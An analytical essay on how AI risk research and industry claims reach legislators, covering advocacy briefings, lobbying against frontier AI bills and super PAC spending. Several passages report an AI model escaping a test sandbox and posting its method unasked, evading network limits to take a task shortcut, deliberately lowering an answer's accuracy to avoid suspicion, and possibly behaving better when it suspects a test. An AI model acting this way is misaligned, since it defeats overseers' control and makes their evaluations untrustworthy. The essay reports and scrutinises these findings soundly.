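But offices with fellows were different to begin with. TechCongress's *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, nine with AI among their subjects. Eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee. The hosts include Mark Warner, who tried to get the Senate to pass an AI safety bill that September, and Rounds, who already had a Horizon fellow in 2023. Both senators would probably have been active on AI without any fellows.

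A fairer comparison would use the offices that wanted a fellow and didn't get one. Open Philanthropy noted in 2021 that TechCongress fellows had received seven offers each the year before, and that 100 offices had been interested in 30 AAAS fellows in 2019. But fellows choose among their offers, so the offices they turn down may be less committed to technology or less pleasant to work in. TechCongress's ban on consecutive placements helps, because a researcher can compare the same office in years with and without a fellow, after checking that it didn't fill the gap with a fellow from Horizon or the AAAS.

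Even then, a difference might come from the fellow's technical knowledge rather than her funder. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare offices whose fellows came from different programmes but had similar training and covered the same subjects.

Small numbers are another obstacle. If 30 per cent of comparable offices cite research on catastrophic AI risk in a normal year, seven or more in a group of 15 would do so by chance about one year in eight. A researcher therefore couldn't detect even a fairly large effect from one class of fellows, and would have to pool many years during which AI, Congress and the programmes all changed.

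## How do advocacy groups turn research into a briefing?

A legislator's office without a technology fellow may first hear about AI research from an advocacy group with a specific policy goal. The best-documented example is ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence because it believes the technology could cause human extinction. Leticia García Martínez leads its work with UK legislators and has written two guides to briefing them.

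In the later guide, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she counts more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were introductory briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. About 42 per cent were with MPs, 35 per cent with members of the House of Lords and 22 per cent with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By the end of that period, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly supported ControlAI's campaign statement.

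### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI started without contacts in Parliament. In her earlier guide, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez writes that she first looked for legislators with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then emailed others cold. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She kept writing to those who didn't reply, and some thanked her for it.

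A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI usually attend. García Martínez advises campaigners not to open by saying that AI poses an extinction risk, because the listener will ask how, and a policy adviser lacks the standing to answer convincingly. She instead hands over the list of people who signed a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI, organised in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and some legislators notice Bill Gates's name. After seeing the list, legislators want to know why these people are worried.

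Her explanation relies on phrases that a legislator can remember and repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built". Engineers train a model on large amounts of data instead of writing its abilities line by line, and they can't fully explain the result. She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that their products are safe before anyone uses them. She brings news articles, which legislators often ask to keep, and cites a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 87 per cent of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release.

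Research plays a small part in this. Her main example is a 2024 preprint from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The preprint examines whether models scheme against their developers. She recommends a video that covers the most interesting results in under two minutes, and often mentions an article about them in The Times. A legislator who sees only the video and the article will probably not learn what the testers had told the models to do.

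García Martínez then makes her policy request, which is to sign the campaign statement. After one parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", she began mentioning practical steps earlier in her meetings. She also uses signatures to judge whether she has convinced anyone, since legislators are too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time. Before leaving, she tries to ask for an introduction to a colleague.

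The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters felt they were taking a risk. After 40 to 50 signatures, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and more constituents wrote to MPs through ControlAI's email tool.

By May 2025 about one in three of the legislators she met had signed. Andrea (2026), also of ControlAI, puts the share at about one in two and the total number of supporters at more than 110. If half of the 126 parliamentarians had signed, that would be 63, so dozens of the supporters must have signed after someone else briefed them or without a briefing. These are ControlAI's own figures, and the second set comes from a post that also asks for donations.

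### What the statement rests on

The statement opens with the fact that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and public services, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it calls on the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

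The opening is true, and an MP can check it in a minute by looking at the list. But it only tells the MP what some people think. The list doesn't show how many experts disagreed or refused to sign, or what the signatories think about how likely extinction is, how soon it might happen and what would cause it. A scientist who puts the risk at one in a hundred could sign alongside one who puts it at one in two, since both might consider it a priority.

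The sentence about security makes a stronger claim than the experts' warning. It is a prediction about systems nobody has built, and it contains no "could" or "might".

The request for regulation is vague enough that people who want quite different laws can support it. García Martínez reports that, as parliamentarians learned more, ControlAI moved on to arguing for a ban, on the grounds that "superintelligence cannot be developed safely or controllably". Some MPs have since called for a ban in debates, but the 100-odd signatures are for regulation and shouldn't all be counted as support for a ban. Saying that superintelligence "cannot" be developed safely is also a much stronger claim than saying, as she does elsewhere, that even the foremost experts don't know how to prevent models from deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

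### ControlAI in Washington, and an earlier visitor

ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, a total that doesn't separate members from staff. Andrea counted more than 90 congressional offices briefed by March 2026, and 279 lawmakers across all the countries where the group works. The group has also helped constituents send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. In the US it asks for a global prohibition on superintelligence, and it doesn't support policies that leave the extinction risk in place, such as a moratorium on data centres.

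Three years earlier, Congress had hardly begun to form opinions on the subject. Akash, who worked at the Center for AI Safety and had helped draft its 2023 warning, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff that May and June. He described them in the interview *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Akash and hath, 2023). He got the meetings by mass-emailing aides who covered technology, and most of those he met were fairly junior. They asked him what a large language model was and how many companies were building the most advanced ones.

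Few of the aides laughed at the idea of extinction. Many were worried, but glad that somebody else was working on it. About one office in ten was considering introducing a bill or playing a large part in someone else's. Akash found about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation, and he thought finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved. This partly fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists mostly help their allies. But he had to brief dozens of uncommitted aides to find those allies, and the theory predicts that lobbyists will seldom brief the uncommitted.

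Akash rarely made loss of control over AI his main subject and instead listed it among several other risks. He later thought he should have emphasised it more. He also felt that the AI safety community in Washington discouraged people from telling officials plainly what they believed. ControlAI takes nearly the opposite approach and opens with the risk of extinction.

### The printed briefing

Volunteers also brief legislators, some with printed material. *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) provides two documents for meetings with congressional offices. Both draw on resources from ControlAI and from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced models. The *AI Safety Briefing* (Torres, 2026) is a four-page handout for the office to keep. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* is a single page for the visitor's use and points to a training programme for citizens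 who want to lobby on AI risk.

The cheat sheet divides a half-hour meeting into two minutes of greetings, five on who is worried, seven on key concepts, eight on solutions and eight on questions and requests. It sets aside no time for explaining how an experiment worked.

It also has stock replies to 11 objections, some cruder than the advice they draw on. When a legislator suspects that chief executives talk about extinction to attract investors, García Martínez calls this "a fair concern" and points to scientists and former employees who gave up money or jobs to speak out. Torres keeps that reply but adds that executives who wanted investment would play the risks down. This addition is doubtful, because frightening stories can also serve as advertising. Torres also describes ControlAI's 140 briefings as "congressional", but they took place in the UK.

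Many of the briefing's claims come with a source, so an aide can trace them.

### "Escaped secured environments"

On the first page, Torres writes that AI systems have "already escaped secured environments". The main source for this claim is the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic reports testing an earlier version of the model on a locked-down computer. A simulated user told the model to try to escape and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model got onto the internet and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

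Torres introduces this and similar incidents as behaviours that AI systems developed "without being instructed or trained to act this way", which is true of the posting but not of the escape. On the last page, Torres uses the incident as evidence that models "are escaping containment". Anthropic specifically denied this in a footnote, because the model never reached its own weights (the numbers it would need to run a copy of itself elsewhere) or any of the company's internal systems.

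The claim on the first page is still true, but Torres left out better evidence for it. During training, the model sometimes got around network restrictions, without being told to, and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut on its task. Anthropic found successful attempts in about one in 10,000 training episodes. The Hugging Face breach, three months after Torres finished the briefing, was a far more serious escape.

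The summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* is only a few lines long but still states that the model "was instructed" to get around the restrictions, so lack of space doesn't explain the missing instruction.

### "Deceived researchers"

Torres also says on the first page that AI systems are deceiving researchers. One of the figures Torres gives as evidence, on the third page, is that Mythos "recognized it was being tested without saying so" in 29 per cent of safety audits.

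Anthropic reported something weaker. Its researchers examined the model's internal activity and found evidence that it "considers the possibility that it's being tested" in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. Suspecting a test is not the same as recognising one, and keeping quiet about a suspicion isn't obviously deception. The figure matters mostly because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which would make the results too reassuring. Given its other evidence, Anthropic thought 29 per cent was low enough to trust its results. It had not tried the method on older models, so nobody can tell whether the problem was growing.

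The same system card has much clearer examples of deception. In one, an earlier version of Mythos came across the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method, then reasoned that it should make its answer less accurate to avoid suspicion. Anthropic found such cover-ups in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, and no clear cases in the final version.

So AI systems have deceived researchers, and Torres describes the cover-ups as rare. But the briefing gives no rate for them, and an aide who sees only the 29 per cent could easily mistake it for the rate of deception. The two figures also have different denominators, since the 29 per cent is a share of tests that Anthropic designed to probe for bad behaviour, and the cover-up rate is a share of all interactions during internal testing.

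### "10–25% chance of civilizational catastrophe"

Torres attributes this estimate to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but gives no date or occasion. An aide therefore can't look up what question Amodei was answering or what period he had in mind.

Amodei gave the upper figure in public in September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), an interviewer asked him for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* adds that he gave a 75 per cent chance of things going "really, really well". "Really, really badly" is looser than "civilizational catastrophe", though he may well have meant something similar. The first page is roughly right as a report of his opinion.

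Torres wrongly says on the last page that "the CEOs building these systems" put the chance at 10 to 25 per cent. None of the other executives quoted in the briefing gives a percentage. Sam Altman of OpenAI describes how bad the worst case would be, and Google's Sundar Pichai calls the risk "pretty high".

The cheat sheet goes further, with a reply for legislators who object that experts disagree. The visitor should say that experts disagree about how large the risk is (10 to 50 per cent) and how soon it will come (two to ten years), but not about whether it exists, and that "even the floor is 10%". Torres gives no source for this. A floor of 10 per cent would mean that no expert gives a lower figure, yet Robert Atkinson told House members that same April that he didn't think AI would kill us.

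The visitor can then make the figure memorable by adding that nobody would board an aeroplane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. But airlines can work out crash rates from millions of flights, while Amodei's number is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. It is still worth telling a legislator that a man who builds these systems thinks disaster is that likely, as long as she knows it is his guess.

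### Is it right to simplify this much?

Advocacy groups have to simplify research somewhat. García Martínez found that 80 to 85 per cent of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. Their few staff had little time to learn more, and some members of the Lords have no staff, so these offices are unlikely to read a system card. Legislators who sign a statement also have to defend it in their own words, so the argument has to be simple enough for them to remember.

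Campaigners in Washington found the same. Akash helped write a paper of more than 20 pages on AI regulation and later wished it had been much shorter. Halfway through his trip, he began bringing a one-page summary. Technology companies lobby legislators about the benefits of AI, and several MPs and aides told García Martínez that hearing about the risks was refreshing. If her group waited until it could explain every caveat, legislators would hear mainly from the companies.

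ControlAI also has an explicit rule about honesty. García Martínez tells campaigners not to lie, not to change their message for different parties, and to be open about how certain they are. There is some evidence that she means it. Staff and MPs told ControlAI at the start that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but the group kept the word because it thought it described the risk honestly.

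But an honest speaker can still pass on a misleading sentence. She also advises campaigners to use arguments that others can repeat, and each repetition can lose a condition. For example, she told parliamentarians that no engineer programs a model to deceive people or resist shutdown, which is true and greatly surprised them. A volunteer who has never read the system card won't notice the difference between that statement and the claim that nobody instructed the model to do what it did, which was false in the sandbox test.

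In all three traced claims, the shortening made AI sound more dangerous or the experts more united. Random mistakes would sometimes have had the opposite effect. Torres may not have intended this, because a campaigner frightened by a finding will naturally keep the frightening part.

The careful versions wouldn't have been much longer. Torres could have written that an AI, told to break out of a test computer, did so and then published its method without being asked. That is still alarming, and an expert would confirm it if a sceptical aide called to check. An aide who discovers that the briefing left out the instruction to break out may stop believing the rest of the page.

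The shortening also left Torres without some of the best evidence. Anthropic admitted that it hadn't known how risky the early versions of Mythos were when it first let its employees use them. It had held the model back for a 24-hour safety check, which missed the most worrying behaviour. Even without exaggeration, that admission is probably more useful than the story of the escape to a legislator deciding whether companies can be left to test their own models.

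### Smaller requests

How much the lost conditions matter depends on what the campaigner wants. In 2023 Akash was asking staff about a licensing system for the most advanced models, a much more modest proposal than a ban. He was also proposing it to a government agency that had invited comments on AI accountability. Many aides asked whether he had a draft bill. He didn't, and he concluded that people take a visitor with draft legislation more seriously.

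To support licensing, a legislator has to believe that some models may be dangerous enough to need inspection, and that inspectors could spot the danger. The sandbox test supports the first belief because it shows what the model was able to do, even though the model was following instructions. To support a permanent ban on superintelligence, the legislator has to believe that nobody will ever be able to build it safely, and one escape from a test computer can't show that. Torres asks for something in between, a prohibition until scientists have proved that superintelligence is safe. To support that, the legislator has to believe that no such proof exists yet and that other countries would keep to the treaty Torres proposes.

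Campaigners can also combine large and small requests. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is a participant's account of a PauseAI event that included meetings with congressional staff. It reports that the group wanted a US-China treaty to halt frontier AI but also supported the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before Congress. After the Hugging Face breach, Public Citizen asked mainly for an investigation, which takes less evidence to justify than the treaty or the bill.

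ControlAI can reasonably defend asking for a ban on building superintelligence instead of something weaker. If nobody can control superintelligence, licensing its development would not prevent disaster, and a group that believed this but asked only for licences would be hiding its view. García Martínez advises campaigners to compromise on details but not on whatever the policy can't work without. For ControlAI that is the ban, though it has weaker evidence for the ban than for its other requests.

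## How do technology firms and investors brief against frontier AI bills?

Companies and investors who oppose AI regulation simplify too, but they usually make claims about a bill rather than a model. When a legislator introduces a frontier AI bill, opponents' lobbyists take counter-briefings to other legislators' offices, using meetings and written material to try to weaken or defeat the bill. Some developers support such bills. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in many AI start-ups, has been one of the most active opponents.

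### The lobbyist's tools

A company that dislikes a bill will often write to its sponsor first. The letter lists objections and may include amendments that the sponsor's staff can paste into the bill. Hall and Deardorff call this sort of free labour a subsidy. In July 2024 Anthropic told Scott Wiener, a California state senator, what changes it would need to support his AI safety bill, SB 1047. He accepted several of its suggestions a month later. An aide can check amendments fairly easily by comparing the new wording with the old to see what the company wants.

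Trade associations send similar letters on behalf of many companies. A firm that wants to look friendly to regulation can stay silent while its association opposes the bill, and outsiders can't tell which members asked it to.

An investor or start-up incubator writes a sign-on letter and invites as many founders as possible to sign it, including founders it has funded. A hundred signatures can represent fewer than a hundred separate opinions, because some of the founders may have read only the letter and not the bill. The list of experts that ControlAI gives legislators has a similar weakness.

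Opponents also cite cost estimates, which depend heavily on their assumptions. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that takes money from technology companies, estimated that the EU's draft AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. It drew on a study for the European Commission. The researchers who did that study objected that the costs would apply only to high-risk systems, and that the highest figure assumed companies were not already doing any of the required work. An aide who receives such an estimate should check how many companies it covers, how much of the work they would do anyway, and who paid for it.

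Election money can make a legislator take these briefings more seriously, especially when it goes through a super PAC, a US campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections provided it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. A lobbyist whose client funds a super PAC doesn't need to mention it in a meeting, because the legislator will already know.

### The "black box" claim

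In 2023 a16z sent written evidence to a House of Lords committee studying large language models. It acknowledged that supporters of AI safety rules often describe models as "black boxes", whose reasoning outsiders can't see, but said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this was "ensuring the integrity of open-source code models". The wording appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page by campaigners who believe superintelligence would kill everyone. The campaigners are not neutral about a16z, but the firm's own documents elsewhere confirm that it made the claim.

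The claim was false. Engineers can read the billions of numbers inside a large language model without knowing what each one does, and interpretability researchers try to find out. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied, "Almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false."

About a year later, Transluce, an independent laboratory, studied why a small model made a mistake common among models, answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Some of the parts of the model that were most active during the mistake were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly. This was impressive progress, but it explained only one error in one small model.

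*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) lists what the field had yet to solve. Nanda and researchers from Anthropic and MIT contributed to the paper. Amodei has also written that working out what models are thinking is a task of "overriding importance", which suggests he does not consider the problem solved.

The firm had made the same claim in an open letter to President Biden, signed by the Meta scientist Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack. Carmack later said he "hadn't proofread" it and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", although he didn't care much about the issue. On 6 December 2023 Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, repeated the claim to US senators, writing in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that recent advances had "now solved this problem". When pressed, he also acknowledged that this wasn't true. The campaigners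 behind If Anyone Builds It know of nobody at the firm who told either government that the claim was false.

Much of the rest of the text was the same in both countries. Casado warned the senators about "America's place as a technological beacon", and a16z's *written evidence on Large Language Models* to the Lords referred to the UK's place as one. Lobbyists often reuse text, and doing so isn't dishonest. But a committee may assume that a standard document was written to answer its own questions, and every submission that reuses the text will repeat any errors in it.

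The sentence also mattered to a16z's argument. Casado compared open-source software to peer review, because thousands of people can read each line of code and find its faults. This is a good argument for ordinary software, but the developer of an open model mainly publishes billions of numbers, which outsiders can't read for faults in the same way. Open models do help outside researchers run experiments that a closed model wouldn't allow. But the claim that openness made "overbearing regulations unnecessary" depended on the black box problem being solved.

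This claim does badly by the standard applied to Torres's briefing. a16z gave the committee no source, method or conditions, and it stood to gain because it invests in companies that build or use open models. An aide could use the system card to correct Torres's account of the sandbox test, but a16z provided no similar document for checking its claim.

There is little sign that the claim persuaded anyone. The Lords committee concluded that the government had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety, which a16z would have welcomed. But the committee had heard from many other witnesses, and it also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The U.S. Senate roadmap on AI describes the forums where Casado spoke as a place for experts to challenge each other. *On AI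 "Black Boxes"*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that the senators who wrote the roadmap still referred to "black boxes" after the forums.

### Two claims about SB 1047

Wiener's bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans to prevent mass casualties or similar disasters, The American Prospect reported when the California Assembly passed it in August 2024. The final version covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down the models they controlled and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as a cyberattack that caused at least $500 million of damage.

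Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, organised a letter in which founders claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The journalist Garrison Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that Wiener called this "categorically false".

The claim had some basis in the text. When the founders wrote, the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which is a crime. But perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so a developer who lied to the state about safety tests might have committed it, while one who honestly failed to foresee how criminals would use a model would not have. Few of the founders could have faced even that risk, because hardly any start-up spends $100 million on training a model. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August, leaving only civil penalties, so the claim no longer applied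 to the bill after that.

The claim about start-ups and open models is harder to judge. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2024), a16z predicted that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development" and hurt small businesses. Brookings replies that the bill exempted small start-ups, small businesses and academics, and says opponents seriously misrepresented four things about it, including its scope.

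The exemption doesn't fully answer a16z, because a law can hurt a start-up it doesn't apply to. Suppose a small company builds a medical assistant on a free model from Meta. If Meta decides that giving the model away is too legally risky, the company has to pay for a closed one. Brookings acknowledges that this was a real problem, because under the 16 May version another company could alter a developer's model indefinitely without taking over the liability for it.

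Wiener later amended the bill so that a company that spent more than $10 million altering a model became responsible for the result. But people can remove an open model's safeguards for far less than that, and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care against such changes. So a16z was right that the bill gave developers a reason to hesitate before releasing their largest models openly. But a16z was guessing when it used the word "stifle", because it had no evidence of how much they would hesitate.

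Supporters exaggerated too. The Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, announced that the August amendments had eliminated a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, complained that the division had gone "in name only". The newsletter overstated this, but the amended bill did give some of the division's work to another state agency and a new board.

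The newsletter also lists prominent academics among the opponents, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Ion Stoica of Berkeley. Both had co-founded companies that a16z had invested in. They may well have reached their views independently, but an aide should know about the connection.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September but supported its safety objectives, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). Lovely notes in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that he named Li as an adviser on AI the same day. Newsom's main argument for the veto, which differed from both claims, was that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. If that argument is right, it supports a law that covers more companies, which the founders did not want.

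### The best case against these bills

Opponents also make better arguments than these false claims. One is that compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If a safety plan, an outside audit and the necessary records cost $2 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $2 billion a year, but 10% for one that spends $20 million. Casado told the senators that large firms would exploit licensing rules to shut out start-ups. Exempting smaller developers helps, but training costs have risen so fast that a fixed threshold will cover more companies over time.

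In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a16z's policy staff propose regulating harmful uses of AI instead of its development. The same model can write a fraudster's email and a shopkeeper's, and fraud is already illegal. A developer can't foresee everything customers will do, so it seems fairer to punish the fraudster. This approach works well for fraud but less well for the Hugging Face breach, which happened during OpenAI's own testing, with no customer to punish.

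Opponents also argue that rules for American developers would help China. In an article on open models, a16z says that 80 per cent of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones. If so, rules that discourage American companies from releasing open models could increase reliance on Chinese ones. But the figure covers only developers who already use open tools, and many developers use closed American models instead. The article also relies on a study that a16z did with OpenRouter, a company in which it has invested.

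The complaint about conflicting state laws is partly about cost. A developer releases the same model in all 50 states, so it has to follow every state's rules. In practice, the strictest state sets the rule for the whole country, even though people elsewhere can't vote there. Lawyers must also track 50 sets of definitions and deadlines. Few of the differences are true conflicts, in which obeying one law means breaking another. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours satisfies both. The burden would still grow as more states passed laws. If Congress passed a single federal law, it would be simpler for everyone.

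Their most important argument is that the evidence of catastrophic harm is weak. Casado wrote in 2023 that people who warned of disaster offered little or no data. A year later he argued that governments should first establish the marginal risk of AI, the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing computer systems. If a terrorist can find the same instructions with a search engine, a law that restricts the model imposes a burden without protecting anyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who, unlike a16z, have no investments to protect, have argued that estimates of extinction risk mean little because there are no past cases to calibrate them. Laws are also hard to repeal, and a mistaken one could delay useful products for years.

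### Should legislators wait for more evidence?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass some kinds of law sooner. They distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring manufacturers to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it's a poor reason to postpone a labelling rule, because the labels provide the missing information.

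They propose 15 such rules for AI. Developers would register their largest models, assess the risks, allow outside assessments, and report serious incidents. As of February 2025, the US had adopted only one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since passed laws that include several others.

Their argument is strongest on who holds the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, since a plaintiff could use the document in court. A legislator who waits for proof may therefore be waiting for companies to volunteer information that would hurt them. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, the public learned about the 700 agents only after OpenAI let investigators in.

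Casper and colleagues also compare demands for more evidence with the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies. They quote a letter from members of Congress against SB 1047 beside 1965 testimony on smoking, without names, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations sound alike, but a careful scientist who thought the evidence was too weak would use much the same words. The comparison gives a legislator a reason to check who is speaking, but it doesn't show whether they're wrong.

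A 2024 article called for science- and evidence-based AI policy, but five of its 17 authors, including Li and Stoica, had ties to AI companies that the article didn't disclose. It still called for incident reporting and a registry, though it didn't specify that governments should require them. Much of the disagreement is about whether such disclosure should be compulsory.

Opponents have a reasonable argument about the burden on developers. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models "practically negligible" but don't estimate it, so their claim is no better supported than a16z's prediction about open models. They also want courts to compare companies' safety documents, so a developer could lose a lawsuit because of what it had disclosed. That risk is a larger burden than paperwork, though Casper and colleagues consider it a benefit because it would make companies more careful.

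SB 1047 set process rules, such as safety plans and incident reports, but it also forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The argument that the evidence is weak applies to that ban and hardly at all to the reports. A legislator who found it convincing could have proposed removing the ban and keeping the rest.

### The RAISE Act and Leading the Future

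New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. Technology companies and their associations lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for changes, and she signed it in December after negotiating amendments. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the law now mostly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

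By then Bores was running for Congress, and a super PAC called Leading the Future had made him its first target. The group started in August 2025 with backing from a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The alliance is surprising because Casado had warned the Senate against letting a few large corporations dictate the future of AI. HR NEWS (2026) reports in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that the group's Think Big arm supports Democrats, its American Mission arm supports Republicans, and its non-profit, Build American AI, can run advertisements on issues without naming its donors. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the funders wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed for them.

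A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
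|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Big Tech's money "buried" him, but his supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future did. He may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI, and nobody can tell from one race what the $8 million achieved. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

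Leading the Future also lost support after its victory in the Bores race. Many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

Leading the Future then avoided close contests. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Sledge calculated that 5 per cent of the direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general-election races, and thinks the PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's explanation, in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, is that money has more effect in primaries, when voters know less about the candidates.

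Its record of 41 winners out of 48 is much less impressive given that many of them were in safe seats. It did badly where it took risks. Two committees, American Mission and a close ally of Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Brad Carson of Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry, but seven of his own group's 17 candidates also lost. Democrats did well across the country, which probably explains more of these results than AI money does.

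Winning candidates didn't always share their backers' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails. Public First had more reliable allies because it chose people who had already written AI laws. One was Wiener, who won a seat in Congress two years after the veto of SB 1047.

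The election spending may still have worked, because its main purpose may have been to frighten legislators who weren't on the ballot. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, says that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" them into avoiding AI safety altogether, in a remark from Wired relayed by Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If she is right, the effect would be bills that legislators never introduced, which election results can't measure. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear voters more. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good.

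After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation couldn't pass without 60 votes in the Senate and urged its supporters to build a broad coalition. That is true, at least for ordinary legislation, but a group that opposes state laws and asks for a federal one gets much of what it wants if Congress does nothing. Before accepting that Congress should act instead of the states, a legislator could ask Hunt which federal bill his group would support and what that bill would require of developers.

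## What do staff learn about AI research from newsletters and trade press?

Congressional aides can read about AI in newsletters and trade press every morning before work, even if they never meet a lobbyist. These sources may well be where most staff first hear of a new finding, but no public survey shows this.

To find out what aides learn from newsletters and trade press, a pollster would have to ask them about a particular result. In September 2026, for example, she could have asked where they first heard that about 700 AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, what they read next, and whether they opened the investigators' report. Public letters sometimes give a clue. Josh Hawley's letter to OpenAI followed the investigators' figures so closely that someone in his office had probably read the report.

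### Surveys of what Washington reads

For National Journal's *Washington in the Information Age* (2017), the publisher surveyed 1,190 policy professionals online, of whom only 154 worked on Capitol Hill. It asked what they used when they prepared for a critical vote. The Capitol Hill staff answered as follows:

| Source | To get up to speed quickly | To form an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| News publications and websites | 71% | 51% |
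| Congressional Research Service | 50% | 71% |
| Research reports and white papers | 30% | 73% |
| Lobbyists | 30% | 35% |
| Events and briefings | 26% | 44% |

Search engines came second for getting up to speed, at 66 per cent, and email newsletters came fifth. Only 14 per cent of staff used newsletters to form an opinion, about half the share among all respondents. By their own account, staff learn about events from the news and look for more solid sources before forming an opinion. They may overstate their use of white papers, since reading one sounds better than reading a newsletter. Trade associations and AI companies can also publish white papers, so the 73 per cent doesn't measure the use of independent research.

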